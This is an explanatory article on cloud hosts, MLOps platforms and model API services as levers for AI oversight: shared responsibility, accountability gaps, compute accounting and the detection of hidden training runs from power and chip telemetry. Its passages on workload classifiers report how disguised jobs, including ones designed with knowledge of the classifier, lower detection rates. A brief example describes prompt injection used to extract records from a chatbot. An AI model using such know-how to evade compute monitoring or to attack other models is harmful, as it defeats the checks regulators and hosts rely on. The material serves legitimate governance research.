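# Cloud Providers and MLOps Platforms as Points of Control over AI Safety

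## What do cloud providers, MLOps platforms and model API services do?

Cloud providers, MLOps (machine-learning operations) platforms and model API services are hosts, meaning companies whose computers or software other organisations use to train, store or run AI models. A hospital that uses an AI system to draft letters rarely owns the machines that run it, and the company that built the system often doesn't own them either, so both rely on a host. A host can protect a customer's model, record how the customer uses its machines, and switch the service off. Because of these abilities, researchers and lawmakers have looked at hosts as a possible place to apply AI safety rules.

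A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs its task well. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer new requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, so where each copy is stored matters for security.

### The layers beneath an AI application

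The bottom layer is the AI data centre, a building that powers, cools and connects large numbers of servers. Each server combines ordinary processors with AI accelerators, which are chips suited to the matrix multiplication that modern AI requires. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term compute provider for a firm that makes such hardware available for AI work. The largest compute providers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

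Customers often rent the hardware as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing power on which they run software they choose. The provider usually divides each physical server into virtual ones, or "instances", each with its own operating system and isolated code and data. A customer with a large job may instead rent a "bare metal" machine and manage all of its software. Even then, the provider keeps control of the network, as Heim and colleagues point out. Its management software also tracks which customer is using which machines for billing.

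MLOps platforms are software on top of the rented hardware that helps a team train models, track experiments, store the results, and deploy and monitor the versions it chooses. Examples are Amazon SageMaker AI, Weights & Biases and the open-source MLflow. A central part of these platforms is the model registry, a catalogue of every version of a model with the data and settings that produced it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), places MLOps platforms in the same class as cloud providers and model API services.

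A model hub is a site where users upload models for others to download or run. Hugging Face is the best known. A hub can remove a model from its site, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

A model API service runs a ready-made model and lets customers send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), without giving them its weights. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these services for their own models, while the cloud companies run catalogues with models from many developers. These catalogues are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and the Google service long known as Vertex AI. Google folded Vertex AI into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026)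 reported that the platform's catalogue offers more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude.

The top layer is the finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people can use without knowing anything about the layers below.

### One model, from training to the ward

Suppose a small company builds a model, Tarn, that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters. Tarn and its developer are fictional, but their hosting arrangements follow the ones AWS publishes.

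To train Tarn, the developer rents a cluster of accelerators for a few weeks and copies in a large set of old hospital notes. Training produces the weights on machines that the cloud provider owns, inside an account that the developer controls. The developer's engineers can read the notes. The provider doesn't need to, but it has physical possession of the machines, and hiding their contents from it during processing would require special hardware for confidential computing. The developer can stop the run by cancelling the job, and the provider can stop it by taking back the machines. The provider is responsible for a power failure, within any limits its contract sets, while the developer is responsible if an engineer leaves a password in public code and a thief copies the notes.

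The team then enters the finished model in its registry as version 1.3. A registry may hold the weights or only a pointer to them. If the team uses an outside MLOps vendor, that vendor may now have a second copy of the weights. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account at the vendor might also swap one version for another or block the release. CoSAI makes whoever serves a model to users responsible for checking, when the model loads, that nobody has tampered with it.

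The weights are stored in a cloud service such as Amazon S3. AWS runs the storage software and the machines underneath, and is responsible for flaws in that software. The developer sets the permissions and chooses the encryption, so it is responsible if a permission gives an outsider access.

To reach hospitals, the developer offers Tarn through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the software that a model's developer delivers into a "model deployment account" belonging to the Bedrock team. The developer cannot enter this account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or users' prompts and the model's answers. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes another route, in which a developer that has adapted an open-source model imports the weights for its own use on Bedrock. If the developer then put its own application in front of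 the model, it could read whatever hospitals typed into that application.

The hospital holds no weights. It only sends notes and receives letters. It can stop using Tarn at any time, and AWS can also cut off its access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may suspend access for customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions about their use. AWS emails those questions to the address on the account, so a ward could stop receiving letters if nobody checks that inbox.

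AWS also makes the customer responsible for what goes into Bedrock and what comes out. If Tarn writes the wrong dose into a letter, the patient will probably turn to the hospital first. CoSAI describes a small precedent in which a Canadian airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $812.02 regardless of who had built the chatbot.

Who can read the hospital's notes depends on the model and the cloud, and the terms change. In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* page stated that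 for Fable 5 and its successors, AWS itself kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and could review them, and that Anthropic did not receive them. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retained nothing.

In Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic remains the data processor for Claude even when the model runs on Azure's machines, InfoQ (2026) reported in July. In European law, a data processor is the company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. Microsoft is the processor for the other models it serves through an API in Foundry. A hospital that buys the same model from two clouds could therefore have a different company handling its patients' notes on each.

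### Shared responsibility

Hosts and customers divide security duties by contract, under an arrangement called shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides servers into virtual ones. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers its accounts, data and code. A customer that rents a virtual server has to install security updates for the operating system and configure the firewall. A customer that uses a storage service leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who may open the files.

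The line moves further when the customer buys a ready-made model. This is roughly how CoSAI divides the work:

| | Rented hardware (IaaS) | Model API or managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, network | Host | Host | Vendor |
| Operating system and software that serves the model | Customer | Host | Vendor |
| Model | Customer obtains it and answers for its safety | Host or developer supplies it; customer evaluates it | Vendor |
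| Filters on inputs and outputs | Customer | Host supplies basic ones; customer adds its own | Vendor |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Vendor; customer configures it |
| Data policy, staff training, rules of use | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A hospital that calls Tarn through Bedrock from its own letter-writing program is in the middle column. It has no server to patch, but it still has to test whether Tarn's letters are sound, limit which records the program may open, and teach its doctors to check the results. Microsoft advises customers to begin with finished applications, because these leave them the least to secure, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. That is reasonable advice for a hospital with few engineers, but the buyer of a finished product sees little of how the model behaves and depends on the vendor's safety systems. CoSAI lists both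 as risks.

A failure usually involves more than one row of the table. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection, text written to make a model disregard its instructions, to get personal records out of a chatbot connected to a database. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform has to isolate customers' processes from one another so that the damage does not spread. The application's developer should have checked inputs and kept the chatbot from accessing the records, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified its data and had a plan for incidents. CoSAI expects the firms to blame one another if they have not agreed how to divide these responsibilities.

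CoSAI holds that every component should have exactly one accountable party, but in its own summary of the framework it labels much of the platform and application layers "shared". The framework also sets no penalties for failure, leaving them to law and contract. Unclear accountability could affect a hospital soon after it buys a model. If nobody has settled who must validate the model after its developer changes it, the hospital may be running a version that no one has tested on its patients.

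Shared responsibility also depends on customers knowing what they are responsible for. Securosis, a security research firm, objected in June 2026 that AWS had introduced the data-sharing setting for Fable 5 without warning, and that anyone with the right key could apply it to a whole account with a single command. Customers were therefore responsible for the setting before their security staff had heard of it. AWS has since stopped sharing the data, but that does not address the complaint about the lack of warning.

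### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that contracts between pairs of firms don't capture the whole arrangement behind an AI product. It calls this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, in which several actors, linked by flows of data, together produce a result that none of them produces alone. The same company can have several roles in the chain. AWS, for example, might rent out the cluster that trained Tarn, serve Tarn to a hospital and run that hospital's website. The links also change over time. In 2023 the paper described OpenAI's commercial services as available only through Azure, but AWS now lists OpenAI models on Bedrock.

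Their main concept is the accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but little about those further along. Suppose the notes used to train Tarn came only from adult wards, and a children's hospital begins to use it. Tarn makes mistakes with doses that depend on body weight. The developer could guess the cause at once if it knew that children were involved, but it cannot see the prompts. The doctors see the mistakes but know nothing about the training data. AWS has both the model and the traffic but no particular reason to compare them.

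Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines any rule that relies on risk assessment. Assessing risk well requires knowing how a model was made and how people use it, and in many supply chains no single firm knows both. They suggest that hosts could ask customers who they are and what they plan to do, or monitor for misuse, but concede that either measure would reveal only one or two more steps of the chain. Power is also uneven, because a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider. In their view, data protection law tends to get this imbalance backwards. It would probably treat the small customer as the party in charge and the provider as acting on its instructions, although the provider writes the contract and controls the technology.

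The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much firms can see. Bedrock's design supports the argument, but AWS deliberately keeps model developers from seeing prompts, and Securosis observes that regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock for that reason. When Anthropic required access to Fable 5 traffic in June, it presented the change as a way to catch new attacks, but customers' lawyers had reason to see it as a leak. Letting the developer see more reduced privacy for customers such as hospitals, and any rule that tries to let firms see more will face the same tradeoff.

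People often confuse what a host can do, what it must do and what it has legitimate authority to do. AWS can suspend the hospital's access to Tarn, and what else a host can detect or prevent is a technical matter. Law and contract determine what it must do, such as check who the developer is, guard the weights or keep the service running through the night. Whether AWS may decide which models a hospital is allowed to use, and who could overrule it, are questions of legitimate authority, which a host's technical ability to block a model does not settle.

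## Why govern AI through its hosts, and where does this not reach?

Governments that want to regulate the most advanced AI models have trouble finding out what developers are doing, because most of the work happens inside private companies and regulators often have to rely on what those companies report about themselves. Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers should check on AI developers for the government, roughly as banks check their customers for signs of money laundering. A private firm that does this kind of work for a regulator is called a regulatory intermediary.

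### The argument

The proposal applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. When the paper appeared in March 2024, developers trained and ran these models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and those used for a large training run had to be in the same place. Such clusters cost so much to build that many developers rent them.

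Hardware is also easier to control than a model's data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can send abroad in minutes. A large cluster fills buildings and draws megawatts of power, so outsiders can detect it. Its owner can count the chips, estimate how many calculations a job has used, and refuse to let someone use the cluster.

Finally, only a few firms own clusters of this size, because large data centres are cheaper to run per chip. A government could therefore deal with a few hosts, each typically serving several AI developers. The hosts could identify the relevant customers by how much computing power they use. Heim and colleagues are concerned with jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer of Tarn, the fictional model that writes discharge letters, would be far too small to qualify.

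Proponents see governing AI through its hosts as a more precise tool than export controls on chips. A government can't easily recover an exported chip, but a host can end a rental at any time.

These points concern only what hosts are able to do, and Heim and colleagues present the scheme as a conceptual model that needs more legal and policy work. Each point also depends on the current state of the technology or the market, so it could stop being true.

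### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for hosts. As a securer, a host protects the model and the machines it runs on, for example by preventing theft of the weights. They judge that hosts' usual security measures probably stop opportunistic attackers if customers also do their part, but not skilled, persistent attackers with ample resources. US law already requires special precautions from data centres that hold health or defence data, and they suggest that governments could set similar requirements for frontier models.

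As a record keeper, a host stores information about who used how much computing power and when, much of which it already collects for billing. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused a large financial loss, investigators could use these records to trace who had built and run it, even if the developer had kept poor records. Governments could also use anonymous totals to see how unevenly computing power is distributed.

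A verifier tests a customer's claims. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model above a certain size, and a developer tells its host that it used a cluster to train several models below that size. The host compares this claim with its own usage data and flags any mismatch. Because a developer might divide its work among several hosts, Heim and colleagues want all hosts to report in a standard form so that someone can add up the figures.

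An enforcer restricts or withdraws computing power. It could hold back a large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government, or slow down a suspicious job during an investigation. It could also shut down an AI system that had begun to spread between machines like a computer worm. Hosts already close accounts, which is easy, but stopping one particular model is much harder because a host generally can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

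Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate. A host might cut off a customer based on information from the police, or it might report a violation and leave the penalty to a regulator. They also treat reporting to the government as a separate duty. Often the host would share its records only after receiving a warrant or another legal demand.

### The comparison with banks and airlines

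Private firms in other industries already do similar work. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check identities and deny boarding in certain cases, which covers all four roles. Some governments require telecoms companies to keep data on customers' activities for a fixed period. Banks verify who their customers are, keep records and block illicit payments.

Much of this carries over to AI. Like a bank, a host already has the customer relationship, the records and the ability to refuse service, so the state doesn't need to create them. A bank can hold a payment and ask for an explanation, and a host could do the same with a computing job. Supervision might even be easier, because far fewer firms can support frontier training than can hold deposits.

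The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the firm is looking for. Airport staff search bags for forbidden objects. A bank knows the sender, the recipient and the amount of a payment, which is a large part of what a money-laundering investigator needs. A host knows how much computing power a customer has used. From this a regulator can tell where to look more closely, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

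People refused by a host also have more alternatives than a passenger refused by every airline, who can't fly. A rich enough AI developer can buy its own chips, and a developer with a finished model can move it elsewhere. Banks follow internationally coordinated standards against money laundering, but according to Heim and colleagues, governments still have to build such coordination for AI computing.

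### Who the hosts are, and where

The market for rented computing is still concentrated. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that spending on cloud infrastructure services reached $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. AWS had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together, these three US companies had 61%, down from 63% one quarter earlier, based on the figures in Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba were the next largest, with 4% each (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026).

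These percentages are only a rough guide to who controls AI computing. AI services make up about a third of the market, and the rest is ordinary work such as hosting websites and databases. Revenue figures also exclude machines that a company such as Meta uses only for itself.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) counts the "cloud regions", or groups of connected data centres in one area, run by nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI accelerators, and that these were in 33 countries. The European Union had 27 of them, the United States 26 and China 22. Twenty-four countries had hardware suitable for training, while the other nine had only hardware for inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

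Counting regions probably understates the US lead, because a small site counts as much as a huge one. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports an earlier census, taken in October 2023, and interviews with ten experts. The experts generally agreed that US regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, but cloud companies keep the numbers secret. In that census, China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but the United States had eight of the world's nine regions that offered the Nvidia H100, then the most powerful chip for training common AI models.

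### Hosts in other countries

This geography matters because a government can most easily enforce its rules on machines inside its own borders. A developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to rent computing power in another, so Heim and colleagues think their scheme would succeed only if several countries adopted it.

The United States has a partial alternative, because international law also lets a state claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far this authority might extend, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as AI projects, the US share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated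 5% of the projects by value, which the researchers consider an underestimate because public information about them is scarce.

The 48% figure is rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and found no named operator for projects that made up 36% of the total value. A legal claim also may not give the US government much control in practice, because the country where the data centre stands has its own claim and the outcome depends partly on whether the company cooperates.

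The same finding is a warning to other governments that a data centre built for national independence may be subject to US law if a US company runs it. In Hawkins and colleagues' census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both data centres on their territory and domestic companies running them, although the census leaves out smaller local providers.

Using this power could also weaken it. Heim and colleagues warn that new oversight duties might make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. ITPro mentions a survey in which 60% of UK industry leaders were already worried about depending on US cloud companies. If the US government used hosts aggressively to enforce its rules, some of these customers would probably move to providers it can't reach.

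### Laboratories that host themselves

Some developers don't need to rent computing power. Google trains its models on its own machines, and Meta mainly uses its data centres for its own work. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should also cover computing power a company supplies to itself, so that a developer can't escape them by claiming it isn't a customer.

That would close the legal gap but remove the independent intermediary. If Google's cloud division checks on Google's AI laboratory, the same management is responsible for both, and the regulator is again relying on a company's reports about itself. Outside auditors could make the checks more independent, but the government would then be regulating the developer directly and would gain little from treating it as a host.

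The line between laboratories and hosts is also becoming less clear. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's place on the list reflects its platform business, so it isn't evidence that the company owns large data centres. SpaceX, however, owns the AI laboratory formerly called xAI, began selling cloud services this year and already has about 3% of the market. A developer that rents machines from SpaceX might therefore have its work checked by a competitor. Hosts that own shares in laboratories have a related conflict of interest.

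Another response is to control the chips before they reach any data centre. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide system that would track chips from the factory onwards and limit who can buy them. Built-in limits on some chips would prevent a cluster from training a model beyond a set size. The system could restrain companies that own their data centres as well as those that rent, but it would require international agreement and, for the built-in limits, hardware that isn't ready yet, as the authors acknowledge. Their goal is also more ambitious, because they want governments to be able to stop dangerous training runs altogether.

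### Smaller specialist clouds

Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. Their revenue reached $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times that of a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, nine were among the 40 largest cloud providers. CoreWeave, one of the best known, had 2% of the whole cloud market in the third quarter, or closer to 6% of the AI part if all its revenue comes from AI.

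Each additional host is another company for a regulator to supervise, and a young company may have few staff to check its customers. A new host that is losing money or barely profitable may also be reluctant to turn away a large customer. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be bought.

Even so, neoclouds are less of a problem for the argument than laboratories that host themselves, because a neocloud is still a separate company from its customers. Rules could apply to any host with enough accelerators for a frontier training run, whatever its share of the wider market. A regulator might then have to supervise dozens of companies instead of three, still far fewer than the number of banks.

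### Models that anyone can download

A host has much less influence once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run their own copies privately. They can also fine-tune a copy (train it a little further), which can remove the safety behaviour the developer built in.

Small models are becoming more useful as well. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment with a Qwen model of about four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Researchers had the model produce many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combine them into better ones. With this method, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from early 2025 that was no longer a frontier model by 2026. A rule that covers only today's largest models may therefore delay access to a dangerous capability without preventing it.

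Hosts still have some influence over downloadable models. The most capable ones need a large cluster for training, so a host could ask the developer for proof of regulatory approval before the model exists. Anyone offering a large model to many users will usually rent machines too. On a rented platform, the host can keep checks outside the model, such as account controls and filters, that remain in place after fine-tuning. None of this affects someone who runs a small model on a personal computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats such private use as a gap in what providers' controls can cover.

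### Capability gained after training

Governments have mostly used the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models deserve attention. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single basic calculation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari points out that neither threshold accounts for inference.

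This omission has become more important because developers and users can now make a model much more capable after its main training. Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of these "non-model gains". Inference gain comes from using more computing power on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, detailed instructions or teams of copies that work together. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer didn't have, such as classified data.

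They give examples of all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Google's Big Sleep system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. The evidence for asset gain is less direct because outsiders can't test models with secret data, but earlier research found that specialised data sets could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would.

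A developer can test its model before release, but not with every tool and budget a user might give it. Some AI safety rules therefore have to apply after release, and Goemans and colleagues suggest governing cloud services as one way to apply them. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit as a developer if governments spread these responsibilities more widely. But Google is also a host and would take on some of the new duties itself.

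Gains that come from outside the model weaken rules based on training-run size more than they weaken the case for involving hosts. The companies that rent out training clusters also run models for users, so Ansari concludes that the intermediary argument also applies to inference. A user who needs a lot of computing power to get dangerous results from a model will often have to rent that power.

Checking inference would be quite different from checking frontier training, which means watching a few large customers whose jobs last for weeks. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. A customer can spread these requests across several hosts, and the tools the model uses may be on the customer's own computer, where the company running the model can't see them.

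Privacy is harder to protect too. Heim and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that frontier developers are companies, and that European data protection law is mainly about individuals. This answer works for training runs, but users' requests can contain intimate personal details.

Ansari reviewed twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. This holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable government running the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

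A new threshold for inference would not solve the problem by itself either. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so any fixed training threshold becomes outdated. They suggest that experts revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do. The European Commission can already update the EU threshold without a full vote of Parliament. An inference threshold would also be hard to apply because heavy use is often harmless. A popular homework chatbot could use as much computing power as a group searching for ways to break into a power grid, and a host that looked only at the total could not tell them apart.

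## What can a host see of what its customers run?

A compute provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses without opening any of the customer's files. It needs some of these measurements for billing and others to keep its machines working. From them it can estimate a job's size and often tell whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users. It can't tell which model the customer is running or what data went into it.

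### What the host already records

Heim and colleagues listed the records that hosts keep, using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small. Billing records are the hardest for customers to falsify. The provider sets up the cluster, so it knows what type of chip the customer has rented, how many and for how long, and how the chips are networked. It monitors the machines' power draw and the traffic between them to spot faults. It also meters the data that enters and leaves the cluster, and some providers record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers don't normally inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

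Suppose the developer of Tarn, the discharge-letter model, rents 64 accelerators for three weeks. The provider can see that the chips ran near full capacity day and night and exchanged a lot of data with one another but little with the internet. It can't see that the data consisted of hospital notes.

A model API service can measure use more finely because it runs the model itself. It counts the tokens in every request and answer, including those the model generates while reasoning. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reporting these counts to their customers in May 2026. A provider that only rents out hardware doesn't get token counts for the models its customers serve.

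### Estimating the size of a job

Compute accounting means estimating how many calculations a customer's job has used. The simplest method needs little more than a bill:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The peak is the most calculations one chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

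Take a customer that rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. A cluster of this size draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. Assume a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and less than a third of the 10²⁶ in the revoked US order. If the customer used it all on one model, the EU rule would apply, but the US one would not have. On the same assumptions, Tarn's training used about 4.6 × 10²² operations, less than 0.5% of the EU threshold.

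The host knows almost exactly how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it may have to guess their utilisation. The 10,000-chip cluster exceeds the EU threshold even at 20% utilisation (1.6 × 10²⁵). A 4,000-chip cluster would be below the threshold at 20% (6.2 × 10²⁴) but above it at 40% (1.2 × 10²⁵), so the guess would determine whether the host counted it as over the threshold.

The peak speed also needs an agreed definition. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶, so their estimate implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴. A host that used the higher peak could report a total about 60% higher than a host that used the lower one for an identical job.

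Setting utilisation to 100% gives the most computation a customer could have done. For 10,000 chips over 90 days, that is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so if the assumed peak is right, this customer could not have reached 10²⁶. A host can use this method to rule out most of its customers without looking at their jobs.

A host that needs a better estimate can use measurements from the machines. Many chips count the instructions they carry out, and the flow of data to and from their memory also indicates how much they are calculating. Power draw is another indicator, but it doesn't rise in strict proportion to speed, so the host has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Even an exact count gives only an upper limit on the calculations that went into any one model, because some may have been for experiments, failed runs or other work.

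Heim and colleagues want hosts to record how fast a customer could compute, as well as the total computation used. If a customer split a training run among several hosts to keep each host's total below the reporting threshold, each host could still see that the customer had a cluster fast enough for a reportable run.

### Telling training from serving

The owner of a 10,000-chip cluster can estimate how much computation a customer ran, but can't tell from that total what the computation was for. The customer could have trained one very large model, trained several smaller ones, or run a popular chatbot. Workload classification is meant to distinguish these cases by inferring the kind of job from usage data.

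Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of examples, then the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that working out those contributions takes about twice as much computation as processing the examples. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

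In a large cluster, the chips also have to share their results before they begin the next step. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the whole cluster follows the same rhythm, although its pace drifts. Power draw rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at roughly one per second.

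Power draw is less regular when serving a model than when training one, because requests arrive at unpredictable times and vary in length, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch as others finish. A service must also exchange data with its users constantly, while a training cluster has little traffic with the outside world.

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence that software could recognise such patterns came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of over 3,000 jobs. Classifiers trained on it had identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds, where jobs and machines vary more. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

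Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised jobs. Researchers have since published a false-positive rate and run such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip. They recorded nine routine readings once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which the chips provide without slowing down. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other samples for training. On undisguised jobs, it was at least 99% accurate even for a type of chip that was new to it. When the researchers disguised training in ways that were also new to the classifier, its average accuracy was 95.2%. Including disguises designed with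 knowledge of how the classifier worked lowered the average to 92.2%, and it detected the hardest of these less than half the time. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the result needs to be confirmed on a frontier cluster.

A provider can take these readings if it controls the software beneath a customer's virtual servers. If the customer rents bare-metal machines and manages the software itself, the provider may have to rely on signals from outside the chip. A regulator that doesn't trust the provider would also want such signals.

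*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested one physical side channel by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The weight update at the end of each training step was especially recognisable.

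Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single power meter for a whole data centre could detect training runs. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96% or more of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results come from simulated power data. The training simulation follows published measurements, but nobody has compared the serving simulation with a real facility, so the false-alarm rate in particular is uncertain.

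*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested on one chip whether such signals could verify a customer's description of its work. Kimpson recorded the chip's electrical current while it did permitted work (serving a model or sitting idle). Software then flagged any current that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

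This approach needs no examples of forbidden jobs, which helps when customers may invent new disguises. But the host needs recordings of everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

### False alarms and ambiguous jobs

Error rates that look small in an experiment can overwhelm a host with thousands of machines. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at a single data centre. If every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster had its own monitor, and each monitor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the host would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single false alarm on one chip.

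A host can avoid many false alarms by combining evidence before it acts. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence over a day, only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run triggered an alarm. Frontier training lasts for weeks, so a host checking for it has time to wait a day.

More evidence won't resolve every case, because some legitimate jobs resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues note, for example, that running a finished model on a large set of test questions can produce the same regular cycle. Servers that only process incoming prompts may also produce it, as may scientific software that repeats a calculation at regular intervals. Their method detects only the cycle, so someone still has to find out what is causing it.

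Some training also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its main training, the model generates many answers and the software then adjusts the model's weights according to how well the answers scored. Generating the answers is inference, even though the job's purpose is training. Goemans and colleagues note that this later stage of training has used more and more resources since late 2024. The distinction between training and inference is therefore becoming less clear, even as classifiers get better at making it. Heim and colleagues expect that hosts will need to update their classifiers as hardware and training methods change.

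A classifier is most useful for choosing which large customers to question. The host could then involve a regulator only if a customer's answer doesn't fit the records.

### What the host still can't check

Heim and colleagues rated how feasible various tasks would be for a host that doesn't open its customers' code or data:

| Task | Rating in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Keep records of usage | Highly feasible; hosts already do it |
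| Estimate how much computation a large job used | Feasible |
| Recognise large-scale training or serving | Likely feasible |
| Suspend or close an account | Highly feasible; hosts do it routinely |
| Check the training data or the results of a safety test | Not possible |
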